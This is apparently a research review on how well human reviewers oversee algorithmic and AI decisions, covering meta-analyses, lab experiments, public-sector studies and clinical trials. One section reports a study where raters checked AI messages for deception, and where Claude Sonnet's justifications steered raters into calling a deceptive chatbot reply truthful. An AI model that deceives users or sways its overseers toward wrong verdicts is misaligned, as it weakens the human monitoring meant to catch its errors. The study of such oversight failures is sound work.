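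The experiment gave participants a harder task than a real system might. They earned nothing extra for being right, and the system's stated confidence was random, so it did not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They could find errors only by judging the statement itself, and because most people cannot recognise a lie by reading it, someone in that position does best by following the system every time.

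Confidence that does track errors can be worth more than extra accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive a formula for the accuracy of a person who always follows whichever party is more likely to be right. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time on every case and can choose between two machines:

- Machine A is right 75% of the time, and a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one in 86% of comparisons.
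- Machine B is right 80% of the time, but a right answer gets higher confidence in only 58% of comparisons.

The person would reach about 84% accuracy with machine A and 80% with machine B, according to the formula. Machine B is more accurate alone, but its confidence rarely shows when to override it. If the person were only guessing, neither machine's confidence would matter, and the more accurate machine would always give the better result.

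Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch moving dots and name the most common colour with help from an AI. When the AI's accuracy stayed the same, more informative confidence scores led to better final answers. In some cases, the team with the less accurate AI was more accurate. A confidence score helps only if it is lower when the machine is wrong, which may be why displaying confidence made no difference on average in the 106 experiments.

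### What happens when people learn the right answer

The main challenge to the pessimistic average is that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn which kinds of case the machine gets wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. Only 10 papers included experiments with *outcome feedback*, meaning that participants learned the right answer after making a decision. These papers supplied 98 of the 370 results. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice beforehand.

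Berger and colleagues then estimated the team's result against the better of human and machine, with and without feedback.

| Experiments | Number of results | Estimated *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| With explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

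Berger and colleagues estimate the advantage of feedback at 0.34 across all experiments (interval −0.01 to 0.69) and at 0.60 in experiments that explained the machine's output (interval 0 to 0.94). They found no evidence that feedback mattered in experiments without explanations. They suggest that an explanation is useful mainly to people who can check it against the actual outcome. Someone who never sees the outcome may find a wrong explanation as persuasive as a right one.

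Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are only correlations, which is the main weakness of the analysis. None of the ten papers reports an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so experiments with feedback may have had better results for another reason. Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the results held in all 12 models. Still, their list includes only four papers that combined feedback with explanations, and one of those, on product reviews and law school admission questions, supplied at least a third of all the results with feedback. The intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero, so the data do not establish that teams given feedback outperform the better of the person and the machine working alone.

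The true effect could also be larger, because most papers report only average accuracy over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with later improvement. Berger and colleagues had records of individual decisions for three experiments, in which participants learned over time to follow a better AI only when they had useful signals to learn from.

When the machine is strong, that kind of learning may mostly mean overriding it less. A person who learns that the machine is nearly always right and stops overriding it brings the team up to the machine's level. To do better than the machine, the person has to learn where it still makes errors, which is harder when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, a typical session of 30 cases would usually contain no errors. The article gives no separate estimate of the effect of feedback where the machine was stronger, so it is unclear whether feedback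 would turn the −0.54 into a gain or only reduce the loss.

### Whether participants could have known better

A second criticism is that many experiments don't support their conclusions about people's poor judgment. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show poor judgment only if an ideal reasoner could have found the best decision from the information provided. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The test applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those ten did so only for some groups.

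Researchers have described an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see a flight's details, an AI model's prediction of whether it will be late, and a number described as the model's confidence. They know that the model is right 80% of the time. Nobody tells them how often the flights are late, or exactly what the confidence number refers to. Even an ideal reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay from this, so if a participant follows a wrong prediction, the experimenters have no grounds for calling it over-reliance.

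Scoring can mislead in a similar way. In one version of the example, a participant who books a flight gains 50 cents if it is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. A participant who declines loses 50 cents if the flight was on time and gains 80 cents if it was late. These payoffs make declining the better choice when the chance of delay is above about 36%. If the model predicts "on time" and has a 60% chance of being right, booking loses 10 cents on average and declining gains 2 cents, so the participant should override the model. A researcher who counted only right and wrong predictions would record six in ten of these sensible overrides as harmful. Hullman and colleagues found that only seven of the 39 studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay.

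The criticism applies more to the explanation for the losses than to the losses themselves. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment with vague instructions can still show whether access to AI raised accuracy. By the same reasoning, if a team scored 69% and its machine 73%, the team did worse under those conditions, whatever the participants knew. But such a result doesn't show that people are inherently bad at overriding machines, or that better-informed people would have done as badly. In the lie detection experiment, for example, nobody told participants that the system's confidence was meaningless, although they did know that the system was right 89% of the time, which was already a strong reason to follow it.

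Before an agency concludes that its staff override an algorithm too often, it should check whether they know the algorithm's error rate, what its score means and how the agency weighs one kind of mistake against another.

### Experiments with language models

Few experiments with newer systems report results for people alone, machines alone and teams, and those that do conflict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, individual members of the public 43.5%, and a majority vote among them 49.9%.

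The researchers then gave people help with the questions on which the model was least confident, where human input should matter most. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 such questions, people alone scored 28.4%, the model 37.7% and people with its help 38.3%, which is less than one question better than the model alone. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance. So people gained mainly by adopting the model's right answers, and the experiment gives little sign that they could detect its wrong ones.

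Xu and colleagues also tried using the human answer only when the model's confidence seemed low. This raised accuracy across all 952 test questions from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more right answers. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added almost nine points. The model's confidence was too unreliable to identify most of those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

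*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar gap between what teams achieved and what was possible. On one set of 717 items, people alone scored 46.1%, people who saw Claude Sonnet's top answers scored 50.2%, and Sonnet alone scored 53.4%. A team that chose the right answer whenever either the person or Sonnet had it would have scored 70.4%. The comparison slightly favours Sonnet, because its answer was the most common of five attempts while each person answered once, but an agency could also run a model several times and use its most common answer.

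Other experiments found that teams outperformed both the person and the machine working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. Teams of a person and a language model averaged 0.534 on the study's performance score, about 10% above the 0.484 achieved by the better of the two alone. Both the person and the language model had recommendations from a conventional optimisation formula, so people working without the language model still had some help from a machine.

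The largest claim of synergy comes from conversations with AI. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had people discuss multiple-choice questions with a language model before answering, and found that a model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict how well people would do with it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 of these participants. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. Conversation with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, which made them more accurate than the model alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that scored 39% alone, still raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

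Whether this is a counterexample to the rule that a stronger machine leads to losses depends on how one measures the machine. Kong and colleagues, who analysed what appears to be part of the same data, put GPT-4o alone at 88.4% and found that the workers it assisted scored lower. The results may differ because of how the researchers put the questions to the model. Language models often do better in mathematics when they can write out their reasoning than when they have to reply with a single letter. If the model could reason this way in conversation but not when tested alone, part of the apparent synergy comes from the model working under better conditions. A fair test would let the model write out its reasoning in both cases.

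Riedl and Weidmann also analysed older experiments in which 1,621 people received a machine's advice and an explanation but could not ask it anything. On average, people with the advice did better than either people or the machine alone. Almost all of their gain came from following the machine when it was right, and they achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. On every question that the machine got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. Most public agencies' algorithms are closer to this arrangement than to a conversation. A Swedish caseworker, for example, gets a recommendation about a jobseeker but cannot question the algorithm about it.

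### From online participants to trained officials

Berger and colleagues note that all 370 results in the meta-analysis come from laboratory or online experiments, and none from an organisation doing its ordinary work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that results did not differ significantly by type of participant. That is some reason to doubt that expertise alone solves the problem, but it doesn't show that trained officials would behave like online volunteers. The professionals in these experiments worked under artificial conditions, and the differences between experiments were large enough to hide a moderate effect of training.

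The most obvious difference is experience, since an official may handle thousands of cases and a participant in a typical experiment only 30. But experience teaches people when to override only if they find out whether they were right, and the selective labels problem often prevents that. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback also obstructs learning. The experiments without feedback had worse results, and in this respect they may resemble public agencies more closely than the experiments with feedback do.

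Skill at the job may also be a poor predictor of skill at using the machine. Riedl and Weidmann found a correlation of only 0.34 between people's estimated ability to answer questions alone and their estimated ability to answer with AI. In the experiments with one-way advice, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the machine as in their own judgment. Two equally knowledgeable officials could therefore differ widely in override precision, and promoting the best caseworkers to review an algorithm's output might not select the best reviewers. This evidence comes from test questions, though, and a long career in one field may bring the two abilities closer together.

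Participants and officials also have different motives. A participant who wrongly rejects an answer loses a small bonus at most, while an official may have to defend the decision to a superior, a court or the person affected. This could make officials check the evidence more carefully, but it could also make them reluctant to approve an output they don't fully understand, or to reject one and take the blame if they are wrong. The laboratory averages don't show which effect is stronger.

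For these reasons, an agency should not treat −0.54 as a forecast of how its own reviewers will perform. The experiments are better evidence against the common assumption that giving a person the final say over a strong machine makes decisions more accurate by default. People repeatedly did better with the machine's help than without it, but still did worse than the machine alone. An agency that expects its staff to be an exception needs a reason to think so.

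The best candidate is private information. In most of these experiments the person and the machine judged the same image, text or set of facts, whereas an official may have interviewed the applicant, telephoned an employer or read a letter that never entered the database. If such facts are common and reliable, officials can correct broken-leg cases that participants in these experiments rarely saw. But interviews also produce impressions with no predictive value, and the counselors in Melton's study still tended to do worse than the formula after talking to each student for an hour.

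## Experiments on which machine decisions reviewers reject

Private information raises accuracy only if it leads officials to reject wrong outputs. A team's average accuracy does not show the reviewer's chance of rejecting a wrong output (*s*) or a right one (*f*). A team exactly as accurate as its machine may have accepted every output, or it may have corrected ten errors and introduced ten others. In several experiments, researchers therefore varied the size or direction of the error, the label on the advice or the person it concerned, and recorded when reviewers intervened.

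### Large errors and small ones

A reviewer who adds little in ordinary cases might still be worth having if they catch the machine's worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in *Putting a human in the loop* with 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Each participant predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students in a national mathematics test, given nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, family background and career hopes. Before each block of five students, participants chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers had selected human estimates within two points of the model's, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 points on average.

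Of the participants, 108 had to submit the model's estimate unchanged and 184 could change it. Those who could not change it chose the model 66% of the time, and being allowed to change it raised that share by seven percentage points. But it also made the predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 points without adjustments to 18.0 with them. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, typically by about 11 points.

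Sele and Chugunova classed estimates that were off by at least 26 points, the worst quarter, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by 9.6 points if the error was large and by 11.3 if it was small. They were also less likely to change very high or very low estimates. If only the large errors count as wrong outputs, *s* was 60% and *f* was 64%, so participants were slightly worse than chance at choosing which estimates to change. With a quarter of outputs wrong, *s* would have to be more than three times *f* for overrides to improve accuracy. The formula fits this task only loosely, because an adjustment on a scale can also improve a small error or make a large one worse.

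Participants had little way of knowing which estimates were far off. They had only the nine facts about each student that the model used, and when a model misses by 30 points, the cause is usually something outside the data, such as an excellent teacher or a bad night's sleep. Everyone also judged the same 20 students, so all the large errors came from only about five of them, and some peculiarity of those five could explain a gap of four percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people tend to leave the worst errors alone, but better evidence that reviewers will not stop a model's worst errors when they have only the information it used.

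The right to adjust a good model's predictions might still improve overall accuracy by persuading more people to use the model. It could not do so in this experiment, because the human estimates and the model were equally accurate. If the human estimates had been worse, seven more predictions in every 100 would have come from the better source, but adjustments would have added 0.6 points to the average error across all predictions. The gain would have offset that loss only if the average error of the human estimates had been almost nine points, or about 50%, larger than the model's.

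### Errors attributed to a machine

Participants in Switzerland changed the model's estimates as often as they changed other people's, but by slightly less. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the effect of the label on professionals, in this case 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI system had.

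The proposed mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then gave the mark they thought the student deserved.

Goulas and colleagues measure the *grading fairness gap*, which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1. Despite its name, the measure does not compare groups of students.

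| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they believed an AI had given the mark. The article reports that the remaining error was 22% larger, an estimate that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, believing that an AI had given it made no detectable difference.

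The errors that teachers left under both labels matter more than the label itself. Even when teachers had a checklist and the mark was attributed to a colleague, their final marks were on average more than a point from the fair mark. Students whose original marks were too high generally stayed further from the fair mark than students whose marks were too low. Some of this may have been deliberate. Several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when they grade, and any such allowance counts as an error in the fairness gap.

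To find out why the label mattered, Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate the source of the mark after they had graded the exercise. They attribute 73% of the effect in the harsh version to the source's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The researchers suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent and that teachers hesitate to correct a grader that looks competent.

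This explanation is less certain than the experimental result, because teachers may have rated the source in a way that justified the mark they had just given. The article also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able.

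Since every proposed mark was wrong, the experiment provides evidence about *s* but none about *f*. Teachers may be just as reluctant to change an AI's correct harsh marks. If so, the AI label would lower both rates, and with a very accurate AI the final marks could improve on average. Students whom the AI marked down by mistake would still be worse off, because teachers would correct their marks by less than if a colleague had made the same mistake.

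### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person affected (*selective adherence*). This can produce unequal treatment even if the algorithm is unbiased, because *s* and *f* then differ between groups.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence in three studies in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written review by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had, but all read that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst review, so the two kinds of evidence always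 conflicted. In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others.

The table shows how many participants followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher. The surname comparison covers only participants of Dutch descent.

| Study | Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
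|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the consultants in any of the studies, and the civil servants deferred to it less. Selective adherence appeared only in the second study, where participants were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan surname. The evidence for this is thin because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone.

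Most of that difference also came from participants who believed consultants had produced the score. They followed it 12.9% of the time for the Moroccan surname and 6.2% for the Dutch one. Among participants who believed an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the two sources and conclude that selective adherence affects both. The study is too small to rule out selective adherence to algorithms, but a gap of one percentage point is little direct evidence of it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite two American experiments by Green and Chen that offer more support, in which laypeople followed a risk score more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one.

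The civil servants showed the reverse pattern and were less likely to act on a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They answered a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm. A third of them named the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. But the civil servants also belonged to a survey panel linked to the government, and may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

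If 1,000 teachers with Dutch surnames and 1,000 with Moroccan surnames all received a low score by mistake, reviewers would wrongly dismiss 86 of those with Dutch surnames and 123 of those with Moroccan surnames at the citizens' rates. At the civil servants' rates, they would wrongly dismiss 83 teachers with Dutch surnames and 50 with Moroccan surnames. Reviewers may therefore add bias against either group to a score that treats both alike.

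It is unclear whether participants were right to reject the score so often. If the score was 95% accurate, most of the rejections may have been harmful overrides. But participants did not know how reliable the personnel officer's review was, so even an ideal reasoner could not have known whether to follow the score or the review.

### Help that changes both rates

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* suggests that giving reviewers an AI assistant to raise *s* can backfire. The research team, led from Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, collected answers from 416 online raters to 3,957 questions, many of them about the behaviour of AI systems. One set of questions asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and another whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The team used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

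Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. The answers appeared in random order, with nothing to show which was Sonnet's top choice. In a third arrangement, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers for which it had high confidence. Raters could edit these answers.

The table compares the raters' answers with the answers the two models gave on their own. The second, third and fourth rows are calculated from the published figures.

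| | Unaided, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's suggestions | Unaided, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right where the model was wrong (*s*) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Raters wrong where the model was right (*f*) | 24% | 16% | 22% | 11% |
| Ratio of *s* to *f* | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ratio needed to beat the model | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
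| Raters' overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. With its suggestions, raters gave the right answer to far fewer of the questions that Sonnet got wrong but to more of the questions that it got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Both *s* and *f* fell, but *s* fell proportionally more, which left the raters further from the ratio they needed.

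With Gemini's smaller questions, *s* also fell steeply, but *f* halved. The raters missed many more of Gemini's errors than unaided raters did, yet they became slightly more accurate than Gemini, which was right about 63.4% of the time. An assistant has therefore not necessarily failed when raters catch fewer wrong answers.

That drop matters more when a missed error is worse than a false alarm. Unaided raters correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans for a household robot, compared with 81.2% for raters given Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for those given Gemini's smaller questions. Raters with help approved more of the safe plans, but few people would accept missing more unsafe plans in exchange if those plans could injure someone.

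These comparisons do not establish that the assistants caused the changes, because the team collected the answers in separate rounds and has no record of random assignment. The models' own answers also came from separate runs, and on two sets of factual questions the models could search the web while the assistants could not. Raters therefore did not always see the error they are counted as having missed.

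How raters used the suggestions still points to undue influence. Sometimes Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list. On the deception questions, only 11% of raters who picked from the list in those cases chose the right answer. Raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its justifications may have persuaded them.

In one example, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the second message was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its suggestions agreed. The team picked this example because the effect was unusually large, so it does not show how often such persuasion occurs.

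Unaided people had caught certain kinds of errors that Sonnet made. In one set of simulated reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that people had cleared, while people made the reverse mistake twice. In one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also rejected 15 safe instructions that Sonnet allowed.

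On seven of the eight sets of questions, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. So a reviewer who makes different mistakes from the machine can be more useful than a more accurate reviewer who makes the same ones. Showing reviewers the machine's reasoning before they form a view may make their mistakes more like the machine's.

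### Explanations, time and training

The content of an explanation seems to affect how well people judge when to trust an AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked facts in AI output with the help of another AI. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. A welfare agency could apply this by showing a caseworker the payslips that conflict with a claim instead of a paragraph on why the claim looks fraudulent. The caseworker can check the payslips, whereas a written argument can be equally fluent whether its conclusion is right or wrong.

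Interfaces can also make reviewers think before they accept an output, for instance by requiring their own judgment first. According to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), experiments by Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures, usually called *cognitive forcing*, reduce over-reliance but are less popular with users than easier interfaces. Cognitive forcing can also leave *f* too high, as in the knee study, where the radiologists gave their own diagnosis first.

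Extra time alone does not seem to be enough to make raters more accurate. In the study of AI safety questions, large increases in raters' time did not consistently go with higher accuracy. On one question, the three raters who worked through Gemini's smaller questions took between 57 and 347 seconds and were all wrong, while the three unaided raters took 27 to 80 seconds and were all right. Gemini had filled in every smaller question in a way that favoured its own answer, so the aided raters spent the extra time reading one side of the case.

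Many official systems make acceptance the easiest choice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. This rate limits how high *s* can be, though it could be reasonable if the assessments were nearly always right. If one assessment in ten were wrong, staff who changed only 3.2% of them could correct at most a third of the errors, even if every change was right.

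There is little evidence on training. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching page about the grading experiment, cites a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. Familiarity with technology may not help either. In the grading experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers who rated their technological skills highly but had no detectable effect on the others, although differences between such subgroups are uncertain. Practice with feedback on the right answers looks more promising, but the evidence is only correlational.

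The same teaching page mentions research by Beck and colleagues in which people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Sceptics may be better at recognising errors, or they may reject more outputs, right or wrong. Training staff to distrust the machine could likewise raise both *s* and *f*. A test containing only wrong outputs, like the grading experiment, would make that training look successful even if the same staff later overturned many of the machine's right decisions at work.

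## Trials and experiments with clinicians

Researchers can often check whether a clinician was right to override an algorithm by using a biopsy, a later diagnosis or the judgment of a panel of specialists. Clinicians may also know things about a patient that the algorithm does not, while participants in laboratory experiments seldom have such extra information.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray algorithm

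*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of certain abnormalities and said whether to follow them up. The researchers randomly varied whether a radiologist saw the probabilities given by CheXpert, an algorithm from 2019 that uses only the image. They also varied whether the radiologist saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. They took as the right answer the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had the history.

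The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On the 0.5-to-1 scale that Loconte and colleagues used for lie detection, it scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88. Radiologists who saw the algorithm's estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them, but did not become more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the algorithm lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

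Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes, which they estimated from 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without the algorithm. First, the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence a weight of 0.26, when the correct weight was 1, and their own evidence a weight of 0.88. When the algorithm's output should have led them to multiply the odds of disease by ten, the radiologists multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. Kong and colleagues found nearly the same underweighting among online workers. This mistake alone would not make a radiologist less accurate, because even a small adjustment in the right direction improves the estimate.

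The second mistake was correlation neglect, which means that radiologists treated the algorithm's estimate as independent of their own even though both were based on the same X-ray. This could even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the algorithm puts it at 35%. Since 35% is above the usual 20%, the radiologist takes it as further support and, with the estimated weights, ends at about 64%. But an algorithm would normally give a higher figure than 35% for a shadow that suspicious, so the radiologist should have gone below 60%.

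Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how this second mistake would affect the radiologist's adjustment. The average error, measured as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, was about 0.22 overall.

| Adjustment if the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the algorithm | Change if the radiologist had combined the evidence correctly |
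|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel out. Correct use of the algorithm would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues favour giving most cases either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. Seeing the output helped radiologists when the algorithm predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, but in those cases the algorithm did even better alone. When its predictions were uncertain, radiologists did better than the algorithm, and seeing its output made them worse. Readings also took about 4% longer when radiologists saw the output.

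For one abnormality, cloudy areas in the lung, the researchers calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the algorithm if each human reading costs $10. The algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even when a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the algorithm. No override occurs in cases that the algorithm or a radiologist decides alone.

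The recommendation holds only if radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether training could teach radiologists to do this, though bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. They acknowledge that radiologists might read differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases that were hard for the algorithm.

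### Heart sounds and a failing machine

A hospital might accept some loss of accuracy in normal times if its clinicians would protect patients when the AI system malfunctioned. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its advice to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

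Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

These figures show both of the failures described earlier. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the system, and their score implies that they rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers. In the last block, every answer from the system was wrong, so participants' 58% accuracy means that they overrode 58% of its answers and accepted the other 42%.

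In the last block, overrides raised accuracy from zero for the machine alone to 58%. But participants who first classified the recordings unaided had about the same unaided accuracy in every block, and from the second block onwards the teams were less accurate than this baseline because the bad advice had led people to abandon right answers.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the system's. This did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that 12.5-point gap is about 14 points, so answering first may not have lowered accuracy. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

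People can evidently reject many of a system's outputs without concluding that it has failed. The share of outputs that participants overrode at least doubled between the first and last blocks, yet most participants reported no decline in reliability. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction, for instance by tracking changes in how often the system reports disease. A physician who sees one patient at a time cannot easily track such changes.

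The experiment simulated an unusually fast and complete breakdown. In the last block, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings. This mismatch was meant as an extra warning, but it makes it hard to tell what caused the final drop. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, either of which might have exposed the errors.

### The Swedish mammography trial

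The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each level. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

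The AI system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists first looked at these mammograms without the marks, then with them. The system separately flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

The counts below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The number of false alarms is the number of recalls minus the number of cancers found.

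| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, with seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The drop in readings comes almost entirely from the sorting rule, which assigns each mammogram to one reader or two. If nine tenths of the mammograms are read once and the rest twice, each woman needs 1.1 readings on average instead of two.

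Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure.

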